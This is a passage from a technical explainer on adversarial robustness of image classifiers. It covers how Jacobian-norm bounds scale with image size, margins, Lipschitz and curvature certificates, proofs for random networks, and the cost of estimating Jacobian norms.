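A linear classifier with ten classes would have at most nine harmful directions, because ten logits have only nine independent differences. Finding 50 means that many of them exist because the network is nonlinear, and the Jacobian at x contains no information about those.

### Budgets for images of different sizes

Comparing vulnerability across image sizes requires a rule for how the budget should change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues keep the typical change per input value fixed, which gives

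ε_p = ε_∞ · D^(1/p)

An infinity-norm budget then stays the same for every image size, a 2-norm budget grows as √D, and a 1-norm budget grows as D. They also justify the rule by noting that it keeps the ratio of image length to perturbation length constant, and they expect the eye to respond to roughly this ratio.

The rule can also be used to compare budgets in different norms at a fixed input size. For CIFAR-10, an infinity-norm budget of 8/255 corresponds to a 2-norm budget of 1.74, more than three times the usual 0.5. A network that survives more attacks at 0.5 in the 2-norm than at 8/255 in the infinity-norm is therefore not necessarily better protected against 2-norm attacks.

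Simon-Gabriel and colleagues combine this rule with their Lemma 2, the earlier first-order result that the loss rises by ε times the q-norm of its gradient. If the gradient's entries have a typical size a, its q-norm is about D^(1/q)·a. Multiplying by the budget gives

ε_p · ‖loss gradient‖_q ≈ ε_∞ · D^(1/p + 1/q) · a = ε_∞ · D · a

The result does not depend on the choice of norm. For vulnerability to stay constant as images grow, the entries of the gradient must shrink as fast as 1/D.

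### Why vulnerability grows as √D

A network's initial weights are random, and the usual way of choosing them makes the gradient's entries shrink too slowly to offset the growing number of inputs. For a single unit with D inputs, engineers give the weights a variance proportional to 1/D, which keeps the unit's output about the same size for any D. The weights are then about 1/√D in size. They are also the entries of this unit's gradient, so vulnerability grows as D · 1/√D = √D. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth proportional to D because they didn't account for the weights shrinking as D grows.

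Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the same √D growth holds for deep ReLU networks, whether fully connected or convolutional. They assume the following:

- The units form layers, and no path through the network passes through a layer twice.
- Each ReLU blocks its input half of the time, independently of the weights.
- Each weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its unit, a standard scheme called He initialisation.
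- Weights in different layers are independent, and different weights of the same unit are uncorrelated.
- Every input has the same pattern of connections leading to the output. Convolutional networks satisfy this except near the edges of the image.

In the proof, the derivative of a logit with respect to one input is a sum over all paths between them on which every ReLU is active. Each path contributes the product of its weights. Different paths are uncorrelated, so the mean square of the sum is the sum of the mean squares. Each unit with n inputs multiplies a path's mean square by 2/n for the weight and by 1/2 for the ReLU, for a total factor of 1/n.

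Suppose a random walk starts at the logit and steps backwards, choosing one of the n incoming connections at random each time. The probability that it follows a particular path is the product of the same factors 1/n. The walk must end at one of the D inputs, and by symmetry it ends at each with probability 1/D. An entry of the Jacobian therefore has a typical size of 1/√D, whatever the network's depth or width.

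The squared 2-norm of each row has an expected value of 1 for every D, which is the case in the table of sign attacks above. For the loss gradient, the same scaling gives:

| Norm of the attack | Growth of the budget | Growth of the dual norm of the gradient | Growth of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinity-norm | none | √D | √D |
| 2-norm | √D | none | √D |
| 1-norm | D | 1/√D | √D |

In untrained networks, the Jacobian norm bound grows with image size under a fixed infinity-norm budget but not under a fixed 2-norm budget. Values for networks with different input sizes are therefore comparable only under a stated rule for the budget. If two designs both satisfy the theorem's assumptions, their expected Jacobian norms before training are of the same order, so any large difference between their norms must come from training or from components that the theorem does not cover.

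Several common components, including residual connections and average pooling, break the theory's assumption about the weights. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. Average pooling replaces a block of n values with their mean, so its weights are fixed at 1/n, smaller than the random weights of about 1/√n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that average pooling reduces the gradients, and that a network that used it for all downsampling would have no √D growth. They trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks for each of three ways of downsampling. The networks with average pooling were the most robust, but less so than the theory predicted, because training had made their gradients about ten times larger than at the start.

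### Enlarged CIFAR-10 images

Training breaks the independence assumptions, so whether the √D growth survives training has to be tested by experiment. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did this by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256, copying each pixel into a block of identical ones. They trained a convolutional network for each size, keeping the number of parameters the same and stretching the filters to cover the same part of the picture. For each size, they also varied the strength of PGD training, in which the network learns from attacked images.

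Copying pixels adds no information and doesn't make the task harder. A network that first averaged each block of copied pixels would be exactly as robust on the large images as on the small ones. Any rise in vulnerability must therefore come from what the networks learn, not from the data.

On test images, the average 1-norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √D even after training, and vulnerability to PGD attacks grew with it. Ordinary accuracy was the same at every size. Stronger PGD training flattened the growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. The dependence on size was essentially the same for shrunken versions of real 256-pixel photographs in 12 classes, so it is not an artefact of copied pixels.

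The attacks in this test had a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, which is about a fifth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale and a fortieth of the usual 8/255. First-order predictions are most accurate for such small perturbations, so the agreement with theory does not show that vulnerability follows √D at the usual budgets.

The growth also depended on whether gradients were measured on training or test images. On training images, even without PGD training, gradient norms fell during training and became independent of image size. On test images, they rose and kept the √D growth. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks return to their initial gradient properties away from the training data. Jacobian norms should therefore be computed on held-out images, since training images can make a network look much more robust than it is.

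A competing explanation attributes adversarial examples to the data. In high-dimensional spaces, a smoothly spread distribution has most of its mass close to the boundary of any large region, so some theorists argue that every classifier must have adversarial examples. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real photographs reduced to several resolutions. As resolution rose, the classes became more tightly localised, which contradicts the assumption behind most of the theorems behind this argument. Adversarial examples still became easier to construct, in the 2-norm and for a range of architectures.

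That result counts against the simplest version of the data explanation and fits the √D theorem, but it doesn't establish that the classifier is at fault. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much is due to the architecture and how much to the interaction between geometry and real data.

### Operator norms

The dual norm treats one output at a time. For all K outputs together, the corresponding quantity is the operator norm from the previous section. Its general form is

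‖J‖_{p→r} = max { ‖Jδ‖_r : ‖δ‖_p ≤ 1 }

Here p specifies the norm that measures the attacker's budget, and r determines how the changes in the K logits are combined. With r = 1 their absolute values are added, with r = 2 their Euclidean norm is taken, and with r = ∞ only the largest absolute change counts. If K is 1, the operator norm is the dual norm of the Jacobian's single row.

The operator norm has a simple formula in some cases. For r = ∞, it is the largest dual norm of any row of J, whereas the Jacobian norm bound uses the average. For p = 1, the attacker again puts the whole perturbation into one input, so the operator norm is the largest r-norm of any column. For p = 1 and r = 2, this is the largest of the s_i that Roy and colleagues measured. For p = r = 2, the operator norm is the largest singular value of J, or spectral norm.

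The case closest to the Jacobian norm bound for infinity-norm attacks is p = ∞ and r = 1. Trying every choice of sign for 3,072 inputs is impossible, but duality lets us try signs for the outputs instead. The sum of the absolute output changes is the largest total we can get by multiplying each change by +1 or −1 and adding the results. The operator norm is therefore the largest 1-norm we can get by adding or subtracting the Jacobian's rows. In the earlier example with rows (3, −4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), the sum is (4, −3, 1, 1) and the difference is (2, −5, −1, −1). Both have a 1-norm of 9, which matches the operator norm given earlier. Ten classes require 512 such combinations, but the number doubles with each extra class.

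The loss gradient weights the Jacobian's rows by the predicted probabilities, whereas an operator norm uses the worst-case weights of a given size. A network can therefore have a small loss gradient and a large operator norm at the same input, if the loss gives little weight to a sensitive combination of outputs. This is one reason to penalise operator norms directly during training.

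## What the bound leaves out: margins, averages and curvature

Whether a perturbation δ changes a label depends on how far the logits can move, how far apart they were at the start, which images have the large gradients, and how much the gradients change between x and x + δ. The Jacobian norm bound contains no information about the last three, so a network with a small bound can have less robust labels than a network with a large one.

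### The margin-to-gradient ratio

The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit, and the label survives as long as the margin stays positive. To see how large a perturbation the label can survive, take the correct class y and one rival class k, and expand the gap between their logits to first order:

f_y(x + δ) − f_k(x + δ) ≈ f_y(x) − f_k(x) + (J_y − J_k)·δ

By Hölder's inequality, a perturbation of size ε can lower this gap by at most ε·‖J_y − J_k‖_q, and some perturbation achieves that. The gap therefore closes when ε reaches the gap divided by the norm. An attacker can choose whichever rival is easiest to reach, so the linearised distance to the decision boundary is

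r(x) = min over k ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖J_y − J_k‖_q

If the runner-up class trails by 2 logits and the gradient-difference norm is 50, the estimated distance to the decision boundary is 0.04. In the infinity-norm, that is about ten steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so to first order a perturbation within the usual budget of 8/255 cannot change the prediction to the runner-up. Another class can be closer, though. If a third class trails by 3 logits but has a gradient-difference norm of 100, its distance is 0.03, which is within the budget of about 0.031.

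Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* that the formula is exact for a linear classifier. They also consider the requirement that pixel values stay in their permitted range, which can only increase the distance. Even with this constraint, finding the smallest valid perturbation for a linear classifier takes only about D log D operations.

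The ratio can differ a lot between cases with the same Jacobian norm bound. In the earlier example with rows (3, −4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), the difference between the rows has a 1-norm of 9. Raising the probability of class 1 from 0.9 to 0.999 widens the logit gap from 2.2 to 6.9, as before, so the distance rises from 0.24 to 0.77 while the bound stays the same.

Multiplying all logits by 10 raises the Jacobian norm tenfold, but it also raises every logit gap tenfold, so the ratio of gap to norm stays the same. The softmax probabilities become more extreme, but no label changes for any input, perturbed or not. Similarly, dividing all the logits by 1,000 makes the Jacobian norm 1,000 times smaller, but the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. Jacobian norms are therefore comparable only between networks whose logits have similar scales, which is more plausible for networks trained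 in the same way than for networks from different sources.

Distances measured inside a network have a similar problem, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can change these distances without changing how it classifies any input. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) therefore divides the distances by a measure of their overall spread before comparing networks.

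The Jacobian norm also includes changes that all the logits share. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit adds the gradient of g to every row of the Jacobian, but it leaves labels, probabilities and the loss unchanged because they depend only on differences between logits. By the triangle inequality, ‖J_y − J_k‖_q is at most ‖J_y‖_q + ‖J_k‖_q, so small rows guarantee a small difference, but the difference can also be small when the rows are large.

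Hein and Andriushchenko avoid this by penalising the squared 2-norms of the differences between rows, averaged over all pairs of classes. This penalty equals 2/K times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian after subtracting the average row from each row, so shared movement has no effect on it.

Penalising the full Jacobian may remove most of the shared movement, because a network can lower the penalty that way without increasing its loss. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020) make this argument for two classes in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*. In that case, the penalty is smallest when the Jacobian's two rows are exact opposites. In their experiments on two small networks, penalising the rows and penalising their differences gave similar robustness against four attacks. This supports using the plain Jacobian norm on networks trained to keep it small,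 but an ordinary network is not trained to remove the shared part.

Neither a large margin nor a small Jacobian norm is enough on its own to show that a network is robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks built to have certified robustness, makes both points. A standard network may have a much larger margin than a certified one and still lose it over a much shorter distance. A 1-Lipschitz network, whose output never moves further than its input in the 2-norm, has a small Jacobian everywhere, but it can still have fragile labels and certified radii close to zero if its training wasn't designed to produce large margins.

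### Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee

The linearised distance is only an estimate, since it assumes that the gradient at x holds all the way to the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko turned it into a guarantee by replacing the gradient at x with the largest gradient in a ball around x. For a ball of radius R, let G_k(R) be the largest value of ‖J_y − J_k‖_q anywhere inside. The label cannot change for any perturbation of size up to

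max over R > 0 of min { R, min over k ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / G_k(R) }

Within the ball, the gap shrinks by at most G_k(R) per unit of distance, and the inner minimum with R keeps the perturbation inside the ball. A larger ball allows larger perturbations but may also contain steeper gradients, so the best R balances the two.

Suppose the logit gap is 2 and the gradient-difference norm is 50 at x, but can reach 50 + 2,000R within a distance R. With a ball of radius 0.01, the guaranteed distance is 0.01, because the guarantee cannot extend beyond the ball. With a radius of 0.03, the norm can reach 110, so the guaranteed distance is 2/110, or about 0.018. The best radius is about 0.0215, which is also the guaranteed distance and roughly half the linearised distance of 2/50, or 0.04.

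Finding the largest gradient in the ball is the hard part. According to *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018), finding the largest 1-norm exactly is NP-complete even for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Sampling points in the ball is easier but usually underestimates the maximum, so certified methods use an upper bound instead.

Zhang and colleagues use the fact that the Jacobian of a layered network is a product of fixed weight matrices and diagonal matrices containing the slopes of the units. Only the slopes depend on the input. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the ball has a fixed slope. Their algorithm finds these units, bounds the effect of the others, and obtains a range for each entry of the Jacobian. Its local bounds were up to a hundred times smaller than those of an earlier method.

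### Local and global Lipschitz constants

The largest gradient in a region is closely related to the Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. The constant can be global, covering all inputs, or local, covering a ball around x. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) adds an "anchored" constant, which always compares x with another point. This fits adversarial attacks well, since they always start from the given image.

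The norm of the Jacobian at x never exceeds the anchored constant, which never exceeds the global one. Entesari and colleagues illustrate this with tanh, which is steep near zero and flattens away from it. At x = 2, its slope is about 0.07, its anchored constant is 0.58 and its global constant is 1. A measure based on the slope at x would therefore miss that tanh changes about eight times as fast, on average, over a longer step towards zero.

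Global constants have the opposite fault. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that a robust classifier's output should ideally barely change within large regions and change sharply between them, so its global constant reflects only the sharp transitions. In their tests on networks with one hidden layer, the guarantee based on the global constant was on average between 21% and 69% of the one based on local constants for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, depending on how they had trained the network. For CIFAR-10 it was between 13% and 24%. The usual global bound, the product of the layers' operator norms, becomes looser with depth. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes such bounds as typically too loose to capture meaningful behaviour.

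A certified radius based on the whole network's Lipschitz constant, L, must also account for two logits moving at once. In the 2-norm, the radius is margin / (√2·L), where the margin is the gap between the correct logit and its rival. The √2 is there because this gap shrinks fastest when the correct logit falls and its rival rises by the same amount. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version for any p-norm. In the infinity-norm, the factor is 2 because each logit can move by L times the size of the input change. Using local constants, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) obtained certified radii averaging 6.14 times those from a trivial bound.

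Even a valid guarantee can rank models incorrectly if it is loose. Hein and Andriushchenko trained three kernel classifiers, older models that compare inputs with stored examples, and measured the guaranteed distance and the distance at which an attack succeeded.

| Kernel classifier | Average guaranteed distance | Average distance found by attack |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.037 | 2.39 |
| Standard penalty | 0.058 | 1.91 |
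| Penalty on gradient differences | 0.045 | 3.12 |

The classifier with the largest guarantee was the easiest to attack. Hein and Andriushchenko attribute the small guarantees to a loose bound on the kernel's gradients. The true distance lies between the two columns. The guarantees for their neural networks were much closer to the attack results. A proxy such as the Jacobian norm may rank models better than a guarantee this loose.

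### What an average hides

The Jacobian norm bound averages over images, whereas robust accuracy counts them. The difference matters whenever sensitivity varies from image to image.

Suppose networks A and B each have two classes, and we measure the norm of J_y − J_k at each input. Network A has a norm of 10 at every input. Network B has a norm of 2 at 90% of inputs and 82 at the other 10%, so its mean is also 10. With a budget of 0.05, an attacker can lower A's margin by 0.5 at every input. The same attacker can lower B's margin by 0.1 at most inputs and by 4.1 at the rest.

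Which network is safer depends on the margins, even when the Jacobians stay the same. If every margin is 1, then to first order none of A's labels change and 10% of B's do, so A is safer. If every margin is 0.4, all of A's labels change but still only 10% of B's, so B is far safer.

Which network is more robust also depends on the budget, so no single number can rank these two correctly at every budget. With margins of 1, network B starts to lose labels at a budget of about 0.012 and loses the rest at 0.5, whereas A loses all its labels at 0.1. A is therefore more robust at budgets between 0.012 and 0.1, and B is more robust between 0.1 and 0.5.

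Averaging squared norms does not solve this. The mean squared norm is 100 for A and 676 for B, so it ranks A as more robust even when B is safer. A squared penalty gives more weight to the most sensitive inputs during training, which may be useful, but that does not mean the mean squared norm predicts robust accuracy.

Margins also vary between images and may vary together with the gradients. Suppose B's margin is 0.2 at its insensitive inputs and 8.2 at its sensitive ones. Its linearised distance is then 0.1 at every input, the same as for A with a margin of 1. The large gradients do not shorten this distance because the margins are large at the same inputs. Dividing the average margin by the average gradient norm would not reliably show this, since a ratio of averages generally differs from the average of the ratios.

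A better summary is the share of inputs whose linearised distance to the decision boundary exceeds the perturbation budget. If misclassified inputs count as failures, this share is a first-order estimate of robust accuracy. Computing it requires no derivatives beyond the Jacobian, and the full distribution of distances gives the estimate for every budget.

An average and a standard deviation may not be enough to reconstruct the distribution of a network's robustness radii, because these distributions do not all have the same shape. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) approximated the radii of individual inputs for 34 networks and tested whether each network's radii were normally distributed. Twenty-five networks passed and nine failed, with no clear explanation for the difference. Even the 25 that passed may not be exactly normal, since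 the test only found no significant departure from normality. They may still differ in the tails, which include the most vulnerable images.

### Curvature and the Taylor remainder

Even a correct margin and a full distribution leave the error of the Taylor expansion. For a smooth network, we can bound that error if we know how fast the gradient changes. Let g be the dual norm of the gradient of one logit gap at x, and suppose that moving a distance t changes the gradient by at most C·t in that norm. The slope at distance t is then at most g + C·t, and adding up the slopes from 0 to ε gives

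change in the logit gap ≤ g·ε + ½·C·ε²

The term g·ε is the first-order estimate, and ½·C·ε² bounds what it leaves out. For g = 5 and C = 200, the values are:

| Budget ε | g·ε | ½·C·ε² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 8/255 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The curvature term exceeds the gradient term when ε is above 2g/C, which is 0.05 here. Reducing g without reducing C lowers this threshold, so the Jacobian norm of a network trained only for small gradients may be informative over a shorter range around x.

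Entesari and colleagues set the total equal to the logit gap and solve for ε to get a certified radius:

r = (−g + √(g² + 2·C·gap)) / C

With a gap of 1, the curvature certificate in the example is 0.078, compared with a linearised distance of 0.2. A certificate based on a Lipschitz constant is sometimes better. If the anchored constant is 10, the Lipschitz certificate is 1/10 = 0.1, and the curvature certificate exceeds this only if C is below 100.

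The same reasoning can prove that an attack succeeds. A step of size ε in the worst first-order direction lowers the gap by at least g·ε − ½·C·ε², so the label must change once this amount reaches the original gap. With g = 5, C = 10 and a gap of 1, we can prove that no attack succeeds within a budget of 0.17 and that one does at 0.28, so the linearised distance of 0.2 is roughly right. With C = 200, the proof of vulnerability fails at every budget, because the gradient might shrink too much before the gap closes. The linearised distance is therefore a good estimate when C is small, but the true distance could be much shorter or longer when C is large.

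In *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020) add curvature to Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantee. They replace the largest gradient norm in the ball with the gradient norm at x plus R/2 times the largest norm in the ball of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In the earlier example with a gap of 2 and a norm of up to 50 + 2,000R, this raises the guaranteed distance from 0.0215 to 0.026. For training, however, they replace the largest Hessian norm in the ball with the norm at x, the same kind of shortcut as using the gradient at x for the whole ball.

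Curvature certificates need a tight bound on the curvature. In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) bound the Hessian's eigenvalues over all inputs and warn that the certificate becomes vacuous if those bounds are far too large. When the bounds are tight enough, their method can find a point on the decision boundary and prove that no other is closer to the input. The share of MNIST cases where it did so fell with depth, from 44% in a two-layer network to 23% with three layers and 20% with four.

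*Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) proposes an indicator based on the average size of the Jacobian entries and the Hessian eigenvalues of the margin. The indicator comes from a second-order Taylor expansion with no bound on the remaining error, so it is not a certificate. It also leaves out the size of the margin and the variation between images, so it improves on a first-order measure only by including curvature.

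### Curvature of the loss

The curvature of the loss reflects both the curvature of the logits and that of cross-entropy, which is curved even when the logits are linear. Guo and colleagues use a quadratic expansion of the loss to derive a formula for the smallest adversarial perturbation of a two-class, locally linear network. The exact distance is the logit gap divided by the 2-norm of J_y − J_k. At a predicted probability of 0.9 and a norm of 1, the exact distance is 2.2 and the formula gives 2.7. At a probability of 0.999 and the same norm, the exact distance is 6.9 and the formula gives 36. When a network is confident, the loss has almost no gradient or curvature at the input, so the quadratic expansion misses the steep rise in loss further away. A second-order estimate from the loss can therefore be worse than a first-order estimate from the logits.

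Measurements of the loss still show how much gradients change near real images. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) attacked a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network at an infinity-norm budget of 4/255. Accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM but 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps. After further training on adversarial images, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The gradient at x, which FGSM relies on, is thus a poor guide to the worst perturbation for the conventional network, even at half the usual budget. It is a much better guide after adversarial training.

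They also found that the direction of greatest curvature tends to align with the loss gradient, which an attacker would be likely to follow. The average normalised dot product between the two was 0.43 in the original network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. The second-order term can therefore be important even if the loss is nearly flat in most directions.

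Penalising curvature raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD attack with a budget of 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. The penalty may also have changed gradients and margins, so the experiment does not isolate curvature as the cause.

These results need not contradict Goodfellow and colleagues' view that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Low curvature helps only when the margin and gradient are held fixed. A linear network with large gradients and small margins is easy to fool in a single step, and adding curvature to it can bring the boundary even closer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that adversarially trained networks are in one sense easier to fool, because simple attacks work nearly as well on them as complex ones.

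### Why ReLU networks still have a remainder

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the Hessian of each logit is zero wherever it exists. Setting C = 0 in the second-order bound would still be wrong, because the gradient can jump where a unit switches on or off. Two points on either side of such a jump can be arbitrarily close and still have different gradients, so no finite C satisfies the definition.

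Many small jumps in slope can have the same effect as smooth curvature. For example, suppose a function of one input starts with a slope of 5, and ReLU units switch on at 0.005, 0.015, 0.025, 0.035 and 0.045, each adding 2 to the slope. The second derivative is zero everywhere except at those five points, yet the function rises by exactly 0.5 between 0 and 0.05. The bound with g = 5 and C = 200 also gives 0.5, while the first-order estimate gives 0.25.

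Curvature in a ReLU network therefore has to be measured over a finite distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare the gradient at x with the gradient at a point some distance away, which captures the jumps in the gradient between the two points.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, prove a general result that needs no second derivative and covers ReLU networks as well as smooth ones. If a step along the gradient should change the output by η to first order, the actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within one step's length of the starting point. If the gradient changes by at most 10% there, the actual change in output is within 10% of the prediction.

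### Proofs for random networks

For networks with random weights, several authors have proved that the gradient is stable enough for the first-order prediction to hold. Bubeck and colleagues study networks with two layers and a single output whose sign is the label. For a typical input of length √D, the output and the 2-norm of its gradient are both of order 1, so the linearised distance is too. With a smooth activation function, the Hessian's norm is only about 1/√D, ignoring logarithmic factors. The curvature term therefore exceeds the gradient term only at distances of order √D, comparable to the length of the input. As a result, a single gradient step of constant length changes the label with high probability. Bubeck and colleagues prove a similar result for ReLU networks with many more units than inputs.

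*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the argument to deeper networks and shows that their gradients, despite their jumps, stay close to constant over a fairly large ball. Near-linearity is enough for such a proof but isn't required. In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) work out the joint distribution of the outputs before and after a gradient step, which lets them drop all restrictions on width.

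Convolutional networks took longer because their weights repeat across the image, which makes the random matrices harder to analyse. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist in them but did not show how to find them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, supply a method and a shorter distance. They prove that, with high probability:

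- The size of the output is at most a constant a.
- The gradient's 2-norm at the input is at least a constant b.
- The gradient changes by at most b/3 within a distance of 2a/b.

The gradient's norm is then at least 2b/3 throughout that ball. Following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/b lowers a positive output by at least (2a/b)·(2b/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the sign must flip, and the same argument works uphill for a negative output. With more work, they show that a single gradient step also suffices, with probability at least 95% over the random weights.

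The step has a constant length, while an image's length grows as √D, so the perturbation's relative size shrinks as 1/√D. No proof could improve on this rate in general, because even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of that order. The result agrees with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that gradients in untrained networks have a 2-norm of about 1 at every image size. It also shows that the gradients are stable enough for an attacker to exploit.

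"Most" in the title refers to networks with randomly drawn weights, not networks in use. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much, and a smooth activation function. This excludes ReLU, though Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would cover it. The more serious limitation is that the theorem does not cover trained networks, since training changes margins, gradients and curvature together. The large gap between FGSM and PGD on the conventional network in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' paper suggests that gradients in trained networks can be much less stable than these proofs establish for random ones.

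## What the measure costs to compute

We can compare how much computation robustness measures need by counting passes through the network per image. A forward pass computes the logits from the input. A backward pass starts with one weight for each logit, works back through the layers, and returns the weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. If we only want derivatives with respect to the input, a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

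A backward pass with a weight of 1 on logit k and 0 on the others gives the row J_k, so the exact Jacobian takes K backward passes, one for each logit. The loss gradient is a single weighted sum of the rows, so it takes one backward pass. The table uses the attack settings of Jung and colleagues and includes the final forward pass that checks whether the label has changed.

| Calculation | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total for K = 10 | Total for K = 1,000 |
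|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| FGSM | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact Jacobian | 1 | K | 11 | 1,001 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 41 | 40 | 81 | 81 |
| APGD, 100 steps | 101 | 100 | 201 | 201 |
| Square | up to 5,000 | 0 | up to 5,000 | up to 5,000 |

With ten classes, the exact Jacobian takes about a seventh as many passes as PGD, and with the 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet task, it takes twelve times as many. The two methods take the same number at 80 classes, so the exact Jacobian takes more passes than PGD on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

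An attacker has to rerun PGD for every budget ε, whereas the Jacobian norm bound is simply multiplied by ε, so one calculation covers all budgets. PGD takes 567 passes for the seven budgets that Jung and colleagues used. The Jacobian's backward passes are also independent, so a GPU with enough memory can run many of them at once, while each PGD step depends on the one before.

The exact Jacobian compares less favorably with FGSM, which takes only three passes plus one for each additional budget, since the attacker can reuse the gradient. With ten classes, the exact Jacobian takes fewer passes only if the attacker tests at least ten budgets, and with 1,000 classes, only if the attacker tests at least 1,000. To match FGSM's number of passes at just a few budgets, one has to estimate the Jacobian norm rather than compute it exactly.

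### Estimating the Frobenius norm with one backward pass

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida's *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* replaces the K backward passes with a single pass that uses random weights. Let v be a vector drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in K dimensions. A backward pass with weights v returns v·J, whose squared length is

‖v·J‖_2² = Σ_k Σ_l v_k v_l (J_k·J_l)

Flipping the sign of one entry of v leaves its distribution unchanged, so v_k v_l averages to zero whenever k and l differ. The squares v_k² add up to 1 and all have the same average, so that average is 1/K. Only the squared lengths of the rows remain:

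E ‖v·J‖_2² = (1/K) Σ_k ‖J_k‖_2² = ‖J‖_F² / K

Multiplying by K gives the squared Frobenius norm:

‖J‖_F² = K · E ‖v·J‖_2²

To use the formula, one draws K independent Gaussian numbers and divides them by their joint length to get v. One then multiplies each logit by its entry of v, adds up the products, and differentiates the sum with respect to the image. K times the squared length of the result is an unbiased estimate of ‖J‖_F², and averaging over several draws of v makes it more precise. (The paper's printed formula for this average omits the factor K, but its algorithm includes it. Anyone who follows the formula gets a value ten times too small for ten classes.)

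In the earlier example with rows (3, −4, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1), the squared Frobenius norm is 29. The estimate is 2 × 25 = 50 if v is (1, 0) and 2 × 4 = 8 if v is (0, 1). For v = (0.6, 0.8), the weighted sum of the rows is (2.6, −1.6, 0.8, 0.8) and the estimate is 21.2. The average estimate over all directions is 29.

Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori published the same estimator two years earlier in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017). They prove in one line that it works for any random v whose entries are uncorrelated and have mean square 1, which removes the factor K. They mainly used Gaussian entries and saw no difference in practice when they rescaled v to the unit sphere. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge the earlier work and add an analysis of the estimator's error.

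One can also estimate the Frobenius norm without derivatives. Novak and colleagues' formula from the derivation above relates the norm to the mean squared change in the outputs under small Gaussian noise, which one can estimate with two forward passes. This works even for a network whose internals are hidden. The noise must be small enough for the Taylor expansion to hold but large enough to avoid rounding errors.

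### How many projections and images are enough

A single projection can be far off for a single image. How far depends on the singular values σ_i of the Jacobian, whose squares add up to ‖J‖_F². Hoffman and colleagues derive the estimator's variance, and dividing it by the square of the true value gives

relative variance = (2/(K + 2)) · (K · Σσ_i⁴ / (Σσ_i²)² − 1)

If all K singular values are equal, the variance is zero and every v gives the exact answer. The variance is largest when the Jacobian has rank one, meaning that its rows are all multiples of the same vector. The relative variance is then 2(K − 1)/(K + 2), which is 1.5 for ten classes and never exceeds 2. The typical error of one projection is therefore at most about 122% of the true value for ten classes, and at most about 141% for any number of classes.

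Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026, *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*) study datasets so sparse that a classifier can change its loss at one training point without affecting the others. They prove that if the combined size of the Jacobian and the constant offset is limited at each training point, the classifier with the lowest training loss has a rank-one Jacobian at every training point.

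Ordinary image classifiers can be much easier to measure than the worst case. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* reports an average stable rank of 32 for a conventionally trained CIFAR-100 network. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, so it is 1 for a rank-one matrix and at most K. For a Jacobian with 100 rows and a stable rank of 32, the variance formula gives a typical error of at most 20%, compared with 139% in the worst case.

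Averaging over images reduces the error further, because each image gets its own v. If every image has the same Jacobian norm, the worst-case error for ten classes falls from 122% for one image to about 12% for a batch of 100. Jung and colleagues used ten batches of 256 images per network, so under the same assumption their error with one projection per image is at most about 2.4%. The choice of images adds a separate sampling error, which more projections can't remove.

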